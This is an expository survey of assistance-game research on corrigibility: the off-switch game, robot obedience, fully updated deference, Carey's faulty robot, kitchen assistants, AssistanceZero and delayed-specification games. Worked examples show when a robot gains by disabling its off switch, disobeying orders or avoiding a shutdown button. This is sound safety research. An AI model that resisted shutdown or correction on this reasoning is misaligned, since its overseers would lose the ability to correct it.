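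The paper finds that making a robot too uncertain causes a larger loss when the robot has more options, since a human can only approve or block the act it proposes. Suppose one of several shortcuts is worth 2, the owner blocks all the others, and the robot has a clue that points to the right one 90% of the time. A robot that follows the clue earns 1.8 on average. A robot too uncertain to use the clue proposes a shortcut at random, and earns an average of 1.0 if there are two shortcuts and 0.2 if there are ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

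### A robot that knows things the human does not

Theorem 1 assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

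| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. With version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, which yields 0. With version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. Legacy code then yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. Modern code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where she refuses, so it averages 2.5. The overall average is 1.75. The assistant sometimes runs code that she would have stopped, but when it asks, she now knows that the code is modern.

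Garber and colleagues prove that if the human already has all the information the assistant has, always deferring is optimal, and that if the assistant has all the information the human has, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, for an average payoff of 1. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking, for an average payoff of 4/3. The extra information allows a better division of labor, with fewer questions.

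Letting the assistant send messages has similar effects. If it can describe everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But if communication is limited, allowing one more message can change the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. If the human and the assistant both play optimally, more information or communication never lowers the value they can achieve together. It can lower that value if the human ignores what the assistant's questions imply, and the assistant could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

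Other machines can also give an agent a reason not to wait. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) generalizes the off-switch game to several agents, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that are corrigible separately remain so together. They may not, as the following example shows. Suppose two delivery robots with different owners want the same shortcut, which only the first to claim it can use. A coin toss settles ties, and the loser takes a longer route worth 0. If both robots ask their owners first, each can expect 1.8/2 = 0.9. A robot that rushes ahead while the other is asking gets 0.5, so neither has a reason to rush. But if one robot expects the other to rush, asking is worth 0 and rushing is worth 0.25, so it rushes too. Both robots asking and both robots rushing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one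 occurs depends on what each robot expects of the other.

### Orders that the robot may disobey

The off-switch game has one decision and takes the robot's beliefs as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that forms its beliefs from a long series of orders. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot either obeys or does something else. The human knows the reward function but sometimes gives orders that do not serve it.

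Because each round is independent and the order arrives whatever the robot does, the best robot takes the action with the highest posterior mean reward. Orders affect its choice by changing that mean. Suppose the robot gives the tile a 0.1 chance of being harmful, and an owner who errs 10% of the time tells it to go round. The chance of harm rises to 0.5, crossing is now worth −5.5, and the robot obeys. If long experience had lowered the chance to 0.01, the same order would raise it only to about 0.08. Crossing would still be worth 0.75, so the robot would disobey.

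Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human never errs. In their simulations, with ten possible actions and ten features that the human might care about, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one. The more the human errs, the more the robot eventually gains over one that always obeys, though it takes longer to learn from her.

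These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. When the simulated robot's model leaves out features that the human cares about, the robot becomes less obedient than it should be and may do worse than one that always obeys. When the model includes irrelevant features, the robot becomes more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys. In the shortcut example, this may be because a robot with no concept of a floor's value can explain an order to avoid the mosaic only as a mistake, whereas a robot with too many concepts has several reasons to take the order seriously.

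A robot won't follow an order if none of its candidate reward functions makes the ordered action best. In one of the paper's examples, three actions score −1, 0 and +1 on each of two features, and reward is a weighted sum of the features. No choice of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot never takes it, however often the human orders it to. If the middle action is to stand still, no choice of weights can explain an order to stop.

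Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A robot that acts on the single reward function that best explains its orders, instead of averaging over the candidates, will follow its first order if any candidate could justify it. The robot can therefore obey for an initial period, such as ten rounds, and check how many of those orders it would have followed on its own. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Without such a safeguard, according to Hadfield-Menell (2021) in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a robot with an incomplete model of a person's preferences keeps a positive probability of acting suboptimally, however long it learns.

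### When there is nothing left to learn

As the robot becomes more confident that the tile is harmless, it gains less by asking and tolerates fewer mistakes from the owner.

| Probability that the tile is harmful | Gain from deferring to a perfect owner | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

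The robot in the last row is certain that crossing is worth 2, so it does better by disabling the switch if its owner errs even occasionally.

Asking also usually lowers the robot's reward. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before it picks up each mug, and conclude that it would be practically useless. An optimal robot asks only when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the reward lost by interrupting. If each question lowers reward by 0.3, as in the first section, the shortcut robot stops asking its owner once the probability of harm falls below about 0.023.

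The human may also not be the only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as an important limitation of their model. Suppose the owner errs 10% of the time, so deferring to her is worth 1.49, and the robot can instead give up 0.2 in reward to scan the tile and identify it exactly. Scanning and then deciding alone is worth 1.6, so the robot scans. If the scan shows ordinary flooring, the owner's switch can only reduce the robot's reward, by 0.2 on average because of her mistakes, and the robot would give up any smaller amount to disable it.

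Being switched off also ends the robot's chance to learn. Freedman and Gleave extend the game to 100 rounds with two acts, one worth −1 per round and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad act, and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it has a reason to stay on and propose the other act. If it considered that act equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on would be worth 49.5 and shutting down would be worth 0. Compliance returns if the human can also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she switches the robot off instead, it can infer that no remaining act is worthwhile. This fix depends on the human not making mistakes, and Freedman and Gleave expect her to make more as the robot's plans become longer and harder to judge.

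According to an argument known as fully updated deference, which Freedman and Gleave credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, uncertainty about its goal does not give an AI system a lasting reason to let people switch it off. The original hope was that the system would defer because people know more about what it is trying to achieve. But if they know more, the system can do better by staying on, learning what they know by observing them, and then acting on it. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply by MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, to CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley.

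A related argument holds that these agents are careful because of expected information gain, not uncertainty. Expected information gain is how far the agent's beliefs would move, averaged over everything it might observe. If it is zero, the mean-reward result applies, however uncertain the agent is. If the agent has a finite list of candidate reward functions, the total information it can expect to gain about which one is correct is at most the entropy of its initial beliefs, a measure of their uncertainty. For the shortcut robot, this limit is 0.47 bits over its whole lifetime. The expected gain per step must therefore shrink toward zero over time.

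Even this overstates the incentive to defer, because some information would not change the agent's choice. In the wilderness example, the weak ecological survey was informative, but the planner had no reason to wait for it.

A robot can also run out of information while it is still uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that there can be a limit to what a robot learns about a person's goals by watching her act. Suppose the robot initially thinks a tile is equally likely to be precious or not. If it is precious, going round it is the only good route; if not, both routes are equally good. When the owner goes round, the probability that the tile is precious rises only to 2/3, even if she never errs, because a person who doesn't care about the tile would go round half the time. If two reward functions make the same actions best wherever the robot can watch, and the person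 chooses among those actions in the same way under both, the robot learns nothing about which one is right. It then stays uncertain permanently and acts on the average of the two.

### Aligned but not correctable

One reply to the problem of fully updated deference is that the outcome it describes is a success. Suppose the robot gives the true reward function a reasonable probability at the start and updates its beliefs correctly. While it is still learning, a person reaching for the switch is strong evidence that something is wrong, so the robot should stop what it is doing. Once it has finished learning, it has found the true reward function, and it resists the switch only when switching it off would be a mistake by that person's own standards. The robot is then aligned with her, although she can no longer correct it.

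Within the model, this reply is right. The robot in the last row of the table disables the switch because that is better for its owner. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the model is wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI system that is meant to optimize human preferences but intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. Because it is unsure only about the color, human opinions on color are valuable to it, but no objection to the paperclips will change its plans. For the off switch to help, the robot's uncertainty has to cover the actual mistake, and designers who knew the mistake would have corrected it.

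Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turns this objection into a series of small games. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, which include the off-switch game.) The human cares about a quantity θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and which the robot must infer from her instructions. One action is worth 2 − 52θ and the other is worth 1. With probability 0.9, the robot has the correct formula. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the first action is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot always takes that action, whatever the human says about θ, because it believes the action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the action loses 50. Even if the other 95% of cases all earned the maximum of 2, the average would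 be −0.6.

A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and updates on every instruction, as the theory requires, but it believes that continuing is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, so it continues even when told to stop. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A correct robot earns 1 and a faulty one is off before it does harm, so the average is 0.9.

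The hard-coded rule fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the human is able to press the button. The faulty robot knows that she may tell it to shut down, so it avoids those situations. Carey tries two ways of removing this motive. One gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then a correct robot also shuts down and does nothing useful. The other compensates the robot for whatever reward it expects to lose by shutting down, so that it should be indifferent. Compensation works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

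Theorem 1 doesn't rule out these failures because it assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey's faulty robot has a wrong posterior that won't converge to the truth, and he notes that a bad prior would cause similar failures. He also finds a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose the robot's model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. The robot predicts every order perfectly during the trial period, passes the test, and from then on carries out the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

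In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave gives the gentler example of an assistant that is certain its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she is biased against admitting how plain her tastes are. Gleave still prefers an assistant that asks only when it is unsure to one that asks about everything, as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated. He and Freedman observe that the agents in their examples fail fairly safely, since they mostly pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the act the human rejected. This depends on the agents' beliefs including the right candidates, and the beliefs of Carey's faulty robot do not include them.

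Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contains a critical error. He proposes a small module, simple enough for its designers to verify rigorously, that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Across a wide range of programming errors, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a small incentive to keep it. He considers this feasible but leaves open how to compensate the robot so that it neither seeks nor avoids a shutdown. A robot with such a module would stop on command even if it were certain of its reward function.

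## A kitchen assistant that learns while it works

The robot in the off-switch game makes one decision, but most jobs have many steps, and an assistant can often do some of them before it learns what a person wants. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares two designs for such an assistant in simulated kitchens. Both start with the same uncertainty about the person's reward function. A reward-learning agent asks its questions, settles on a policy and then carries it out. An assistive agent has a single policy that covers both asking and cooking, so it can cook a little, ask, and then cook some more.

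### A decision problem with a hidden reward

The assistive agent is modeled as a player in an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined under its older name. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and parameter θ, which fixes the reward function. The person sees θ and the agent doesn't, but both know how likely each value was. At every step, both observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, so neither motive has to be written into the objective.

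If the agent knows how the person would behave for each value of θ, it can treat her as part of its environment. It then faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden part is θ, and the person's behavior is evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent needs to track only the current state of the world and its posterior over θ.

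A plan for this problem can branch, as in "make the dough, ask, and use blueberries if she says blueberry". While such branches remain, the agent's later actions depend on θ, so the mean-reward theorem does not apply.

### Learning first and acting afterwards

Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is a special case of the same model, in which all communication happens in a first phase and the agent does all its work in a second. The agent can't learn anything more about θ in the second phase, so its plan there has no branches that depend on θ. The theorem therefore applies, and the agent maximizes its posterior mean reward.

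In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The expected value of making 90 paperclips is 90 times the mean of θ, and making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. If every value of θ is equally likely and the robot has learned nothing, the mean is 0.5 and it makes 50 of each. A robot certain that θ was 0.5 would do the same, even though the choice resembles hedging. The learning robot switches to 90 paperclips when the mean passes 5/9, however uncertain it still is.

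The person can do better by considering how the robot will respond to her two items. If she just makes what she prefers, she makes two paperclips whenever θ is above 0.5. The robot then estimates the mean of θ as 0.75 and makes 90 more paperclips. This is a mistake if θ is 0.52, because they are worth only 46.8, while 50 of each item would be worth 50. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each. Her best rule is to make one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, which raises the average total reward from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because the robot's mistakes are rare, but it comes entirely from the person knowing that the robot will act on an average.

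### Dough first, filling later

In Shah and colleagues' main kitchen example, the assistant has to bake a pie without knowing whether the person wants apple, blueberry or cherry. She is out and interrupting her is undesirable, but the assistant knows when she will be back. All three pies need the same dough, so the assistant makes it at once, waits until she returns to ask about the filling, and then finishes the pie. If she will return too late for that, it bakes an apple pie without asking, because apple is the most likely choice under its prior.

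The reward-learning agent can't do this, because it would have to act, then learn, then act again. Shah and colleagues say that, depending on the method and its settings, it may instead wait for her to come home, ask, and start the pie from scratch, or it may skip the question and bake an apple pie.

Suppose the job has six steps. The dough takes two, and the filling, the baking and a question take one each. The person wants apple with probability 0.5, blueberry with probability 0.3 and cherry with probability 0.2. The pie she wants is worth 3, either of the others is worth 1, and a question lowers the reward by 0.1 if she is at home. Baking an apple pie without asking has an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, while asking first gives 3 − 0.1 = 2.9.

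| Step at which she comes home | Assistive agent | Reward-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Asks and bakes the pie she wants (2.9) | Asks and bakes the pie she wants (2.9) |
| 3 or 4 | Makes dough, asks, bakes the pie she wants (2.9) | Bakes apple without asking (2.0) |
| 5 or later | Bakes apple without asking (2.0) | Bakes apple without asking (2.0) |

If she comes home at step 4, the assistive agent finishes the dough at the end of step 2 and could add the apples at step 3, but it waits one step. This is caution as defined earlier, because the agent could fill the pie immediately and couldn't undo it. An assistant certain of the mean reward would value apple at 2, blueberry at 1.6 and cherry at 1.4, so it would have no reason to wait. An assistant that was uncertain but couldn't ask would also make apple pie.

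Apart from the wait, the assistive agent does more, and sooner, than a reward-learning agent that must have an answer before acting. The reward-learning agent would not start the dough until step 4, and the delay would gain nothing, because every candidate reward function favors making the dough.

### Questions that may never matter

In another version of the kitchen, the assistant knows that the person wants an apple pie, but there is a 20% chance that some of the apples have worms. It doesn't know whether she wants wormy apples in her compost bin or the trash. The assistive agent picks up the apples first and asks about the bins only if it finds worms. Before it sees any apples, a reward-learning agent has to decide whether to ask.

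Suppose the pie is worth 2, using the wrong bin loses 2, the two bins are equally likely to be right, and a question lowers the reward by 0.1. Asking only when there are worms is worth 2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.98. Asking in advance every time is worth 1.9, and never asking is worth 1.8.

The gap matters more when asking lowers the reward by more. An assistive agent holding a wormy apple will ask if the question lowers its reward by less than 1, which is what it expects to lose by guessing. The reward-learning agent must ask in advance, when there is a four in five chance that the answer will be useless, so it will ask only if the question lowers its reward by less than 0.2. Between those two amounts, the assistive agent checks before using a bin and the reward-learning agent guesses. Both are equally unsure about the bins, but the assistive agent is more careful because it can wait to ask until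 it knows whether the answer matters.

In a further version, the person cooks too, and the assistant can learn whether she wants cake or cherry pie without asking. Taking the dough first would be the quicker start for either dessert. But Shah and colleagues assume that she wants to show the assistant what she is making, so she takes the chocolate first if she wants cake. The assistant waits to see what she picks up and then adds the right ingredients from its side of the kitchen. If she takes the dough, it infers that she wants pie, since she would have taken the chocolate for a cake. Reward learning has no natural way to handle this, because each of her actions both advances the cooking and conveys information.

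The inference depends on the assistant being right about how she signals. If she took the dough first whichever dessert she wanted, the assistant would confidently bake a cherry pie every time she wanted cake.

### A comparison with penalties for side effects

Shah and colleagues connect the pie example to impact regularization, a family of methods that penalize an agent for side effects. One such method penalizes actions that reduce the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. In an appendix, they describe the assistive agent as preserving its option value, because making dough keeps all three pies possible while making a filling rules out two of them. The agent does this without a penalty because it expects to learn which pie the human wants.

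According to the appendix, the penalty's effect also depends on where the designer applies it. If the designer subtracts a large penalty from the reward at each step, baking any pie becomes a net loss, so the agent has no use for dough and does nothing. If the designer instead subtracts the penalty when comparing the long-run values of the available actions, making dough incurs no penalty because it closes off no options, and the agent makes the dough and stops there. This looks like the assistive agent's behavior until the person comes home. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, later made the connection exact for an agent that is told its true objective after a delay.

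### What the waiting depends on

The assistant in the pie example waits because the person will tell it more, waiting loses little reward, and the assistant can foresee both. If any of these conditions fails, the assistant becomes less cautious or its caution serves no purpose.

Suppose that she comes home at step 4 only with probability h, and otherwise not until the pie is due. Suppose also that each step of delay lowers the reward by d, perhaps because she likes to eat early. An assistant that finishes an apple pie as soon as possible earns 2. If it waits and she arrives, it earns 2.9 − 2d. If it waits and she doesn't, it adds the apples at step 4 and earns 2 − d. Waiting is therefore better when

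0.9 × h > d × (1 + h).

If she is certain to come, the assistant waits as long as d is below 0.45. If the chance is one half, the limit is 0.3, and if it is one in ten, the limit is about 0.08. If she is certain not to come, any loss from delay makes the assistant add the apples at step 3. Its uncertainty about her taste is the same in all these cases.

A planner also has to anticipate its own learning. An assistant might update its posterior whenever the person says something but always plan as if its current mean reward were final. It would then assign no value to waiting. With any positive d, it would add the apples at step 3 and learn about the blueberries when the pie is in the oven. Designers might miss this problem because the assistant does respond to feedback when it comes.

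The opposite error makes an assistant cautious for no benefit. A common shortcut for partially observable problems is to assume that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. At step 3, an assistant using this shortcut believes that if it waits, it will learn her choice without asking, so it waits whenever d is below 1. When she comes home, it doesn't ask, because asking would lose 0.1 for information it expects to get anyway. It keeps waiting until step 5, the last step at which it can add a filling, and then bakes the apple pie two steps late.

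### Building houses in Minecraft

Planning well with a hidden reward is computationally hard, and Shah and colleagues' kitchens are tiny. For years, researchers studied assistance games with about ten possible reward functions or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled these games up to a version of the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person has in mind. The reward at each step is the reduction in the number of actions still needed to finish the house, so correctly placing or breaking a block gives +1 and doing so incorrectly gives −1.

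Their method adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network also predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, so the search can consider what she might do next. Her actions carry information about the design, so the search can in principle account for the benefit of waiting to see them. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning ahead. They tested each assistant on 1,000 houses with a simulated person trained to imitate human builders.

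| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO with a memory of past steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it skipped the search at test time, which suggests that its network had absorbed the results of planning during training. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

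The game has the same structure as the pie. The assistant needs to know very little about the design to dig a foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations. In one of the published examples, the assistant watches the person outline the foundation and digs it out. In another, it builds the walls one block too high, and when the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the rest.

The three measures in the table don't track caution, such as how often the assistant put off a doubtful block or how long it waited for more evidence. The PPO assistant in the second row built 0% of the house, as would an assistant that did nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute that result to noisy feedback, which made it hard for the assistant to learn both to predict the design and to act on its predictions at the same time. They report that PPO builds a house easily when it knows the design. An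 assistant that contributes nothing when the goal is hidden may have failed to learn, so its inactivity is poor evidence of caution.

The game also gives an assistant little reason to be careful. A block that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the assistant gains on average by placing any block that is more likely right than wrong. Placing a wrong block gives −1 and breaking it gives +1, so the assistant can easily undo a mistake and, apart from discounting, lose only time. The assistant can only move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so it cannot ask questions, although Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games encourage an assistant to interact with its user to resolve its uncertainty.

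### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but there is no proof that it plays optimally. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove such guarantees for a simpler game that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. As in the office-supplies example, her action both earns reward and sends a signal, but here the two have not agreed on what each action means and must work it out as they play.

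The authors measure success by assistance regret. For T rounds, this is

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned),

where the best pair is chosen in hindsight and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the benchmark would be the best that the two could have done with fixed policies. Finding that pair is hard because there are so many candidates. With ten possible preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and prove that no efficient algorithm can do the same for a higher α unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

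Their algorithms keep regret over T rounds to roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round, measured against 63% of the best total, shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. Regret grows only like the square root of T if the person and the assistant start with a shared codebook that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant. The person's algorithm rarely changes its strategy, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

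Assistance regret doesn't measure caution either, and this game leaves little room for caution. The assistant must respond in every round, so it can't wait for a better signal. Only what the players have learned carries over between rounds, so no action is irreversible. The assistant also sees only the reward of the response it chose, so it must try a response to learn its reward, just as the planner could learn about the wilderness only by building on it.

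Even in a game with dangerous actions, assistance regret would not show whether the assistant had taken them, because it measures only the total shortfall in reward. A shortfall of 100 over 10,000 rounds could come from losing 0.01 in every round or from losing the whole reward in 100 rounds.

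## Agents that expect to be corrected later

The pie assistant held off on the filling because it knew when the person would be home. Often, though, an agent knows only that clearer instructions will come at some point. Turner and colleagues give the example of an Uber driver without a passenger, who may wait near many likely customers because the next one will choose the route. To analyze such cases, they define the delayed-specification game, a kind of assistance game.

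The agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At a random time, a person tells it the complete true reward function, and until then she tells it nothing. Her message has no other effect on the world, and its timing does not depend on anything the agent does. Once the agent knows the true reward function, it follows the best policy for that function, so the problem is how to act until then.

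### A hall and two workshops

Suppose a robot does odd jobs in a hall for a reward of 0.5 per step. The hall leads to two workshops, and once the robot enters one, it can never leave. One workshop gives 1.5 per step and the other gives 0.5. The robot thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, and its owner will eventually tell it which one is. The discount factor is 0.9.

The optimal value of a state under a reward function is the highest return an agent could expect from that state if it knew the function was correct. Let V̄(s) be the average of this value over the candidate reward functions. In a workshop, the mean reward is 1 per step and the robot has no choices left, so V̄ is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the hall, a robot that knows the correct reward function collects 0.5 on the first step and 1.5 on every later step, so V̄ is 0.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.

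A robot certain of the mean reward would believe that each workshop gave 1, and would value the hall at only 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. The other 4.5 of the hall's value comes from choosing a workshop after hearing the news instead of before, like the quasi-option value of undeveloped land.

Theorem 2.7 in Turner and colleagues' paper gives the expected return of any way of behaving before the news arrives. If it arrives at step t, the return is

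E[Σ γⁱ × R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ × V̄(sₜ)],

where sᵢ is the state at step i and the sum runs over the steps before t. Before step t, the agent's path cannot depend on which reward function is correct, so the mean-reward argument applies and R̄ takes the place of R. After step t, the path does depend on it. The agent then collects the average of the best values, which is at least as high as the best value under the average.

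The paper writes the second term using a quantity called POWER, the average reward per step that the agent could earn from the next step onward if it knew the true reward function. POWER equals (1 − γ)/γ × (V̄(s) − R̄(s)), which is 1 for a workshop and 1.5 for the hall. The agent should maximize its POWER at the time of correction if every state has the same mean reward, and the mean reward until then if every state has the same POWER.

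In the example, entering a workshop immediately is worth 9.5. If the robot knows that the news will arrive at step t and stays in the hall until then, its return is 5 + 9 × 0.9ᵗ. It should therefore wait if the news is at most six steps away, and otherwise enter a workshop immediately.

### A constant chance of correction

Suppose instead that the news arrives with the same probability p at every step. Theorem 2.9 shows that the agent should then act as if it were certain of the reward function

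R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s),

with a discount factor of (1 − p) × γ. At each step, the agent either hears the news and collects the optimal value from where it stands, or hears nothing and collects the mean reward. The discount factor is lower because the waiting phase may end at any step. This turns a problem with a hidden reward function into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

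A workshop has R′ = (1 − p) + 10p = 1 + 9p, and the hall has R′ = 0.5(1 − p) + 14p = 0.5 + 13.5p. The hall is better if 4.5p is greater than 0.5, so the robot keeps its choices open only if p exceeds 1/9. Comparing a single step of delay gives the same answer, since waiting gains the robot 14 − 10 = 4 with probability p, when the news arrives, and loses it 0.5 with probability 1 − p.

Waiting is worth 10.8 if p is 0.2 but only 7.8 if p is 0.05, against 9.5 for entering at once. As p goes to zero, R′ approaches R̄, and the robot maximizes the mean reward as if nobody would ever correct it. The robot passes both checks from the first section, because it enters a workshop if it is certain that the mean reward is the true one, and also if it has no chance of learning more about the reward.

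If p is 1/9, the average wait is nine steps, although a robot that knew exactly when the news would arrive would wait at most six. Because of discounting, the robot gains more when news arrives earlier than average than it loses when news arrives equally late, so uncertainty about the timing favors waiting.

Turner and colleagues recommend a constant p when the designer knows only the average delay, because it assumes the least beyond that average. With a constant p, a robot that has waited a hundred steps still expects the news as soon as it did at the start. Suppose instead that the robot is 90% sure that its owner will correct it with probability 0.2 per step, and otherwise believes that she never will. Each step without a correction makes it less confident that she will. After nine such steps, the probability of a correction at the next step falls below 1/9, and the robot stops waiting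 and picks a workshop.

### Attainable utility preservation

The delayed game partly explains why an earlier method works. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that designers rarely write the right reward function the first time. They write one, the agent optimizes it, and they correct it when they see what goes wrong. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, later corrections are much less useful.

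Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a primary reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones that the designer can draw at random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest return that the agent could get under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|,

where the no-op is doing nothing for one step and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (The original version also rescales the penalty.) The auxiliary functions contain no information about what the designers want. The hope is that breaking things changes the agent's ability to pursue most goals, including the right one. In a test on a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves from square to square, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

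An agent of this kind treats its reward R as certainly correct, and the penalty affects its behavior as the prospect of correction does in the delayed game.

Turner and colleagues (2022) use the delayed game to evaluate the method in two gridworlds. In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner from which the agent cannot retrieve it. In Damage, the shortest path runs into a pacing person. The researchers compare the penalized agent with a standard agent that maximizes only the primary reward. After ten steps, each agent learns the true reward function. Its score is what it has earned under that function so far plus the most it could earn from then on. The researchers draw 1,000 true reward functions at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. They also test a reward function that penalizes the side effect, and the negation of that function.

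| Penalized agent's score minus standard agent's score | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions on which the penalized agent did better | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean difference on random functions | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference on random functions | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference if the true function penalizes the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Difference if the true function is the negation of that | −2 | −20 |

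Turner and colleagues note that the two large differences are unsurprising, because they designed the method to pass these cases. The random functions are a more general test. At the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 250. The mean advantage on the random functions is about 6% of that maximum in Options and only 0.5% in Damage.

Turner and colleagues don't know why the two environments differ. One possibility is that the pacing person changes the state at every step, so an agent that leaves the person alone cannot stay in the single state with the highest reward. Whatever the cause, running into a person had little effect on the agent's average ability to satisfy random goals. The method would have to avoid the collision for some other reason, such as a large effect on a few goals.

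### What the model does not derive

Turner and colleagues also rewrite the reward function of Theorem 2.9 so that it resembles the penalty. In this form the agent maximizes

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) × (V̄(s₀) − V̄(s)),

where s₀ is the state the agent would be in by now if it had followed the no-op policy from the start. (If that state is random, V̄(s₀) is an average.) The loss of V̄ in the second term looks like the penalty in attainable utility preservation, but the three parts of that penalty have different justifications.

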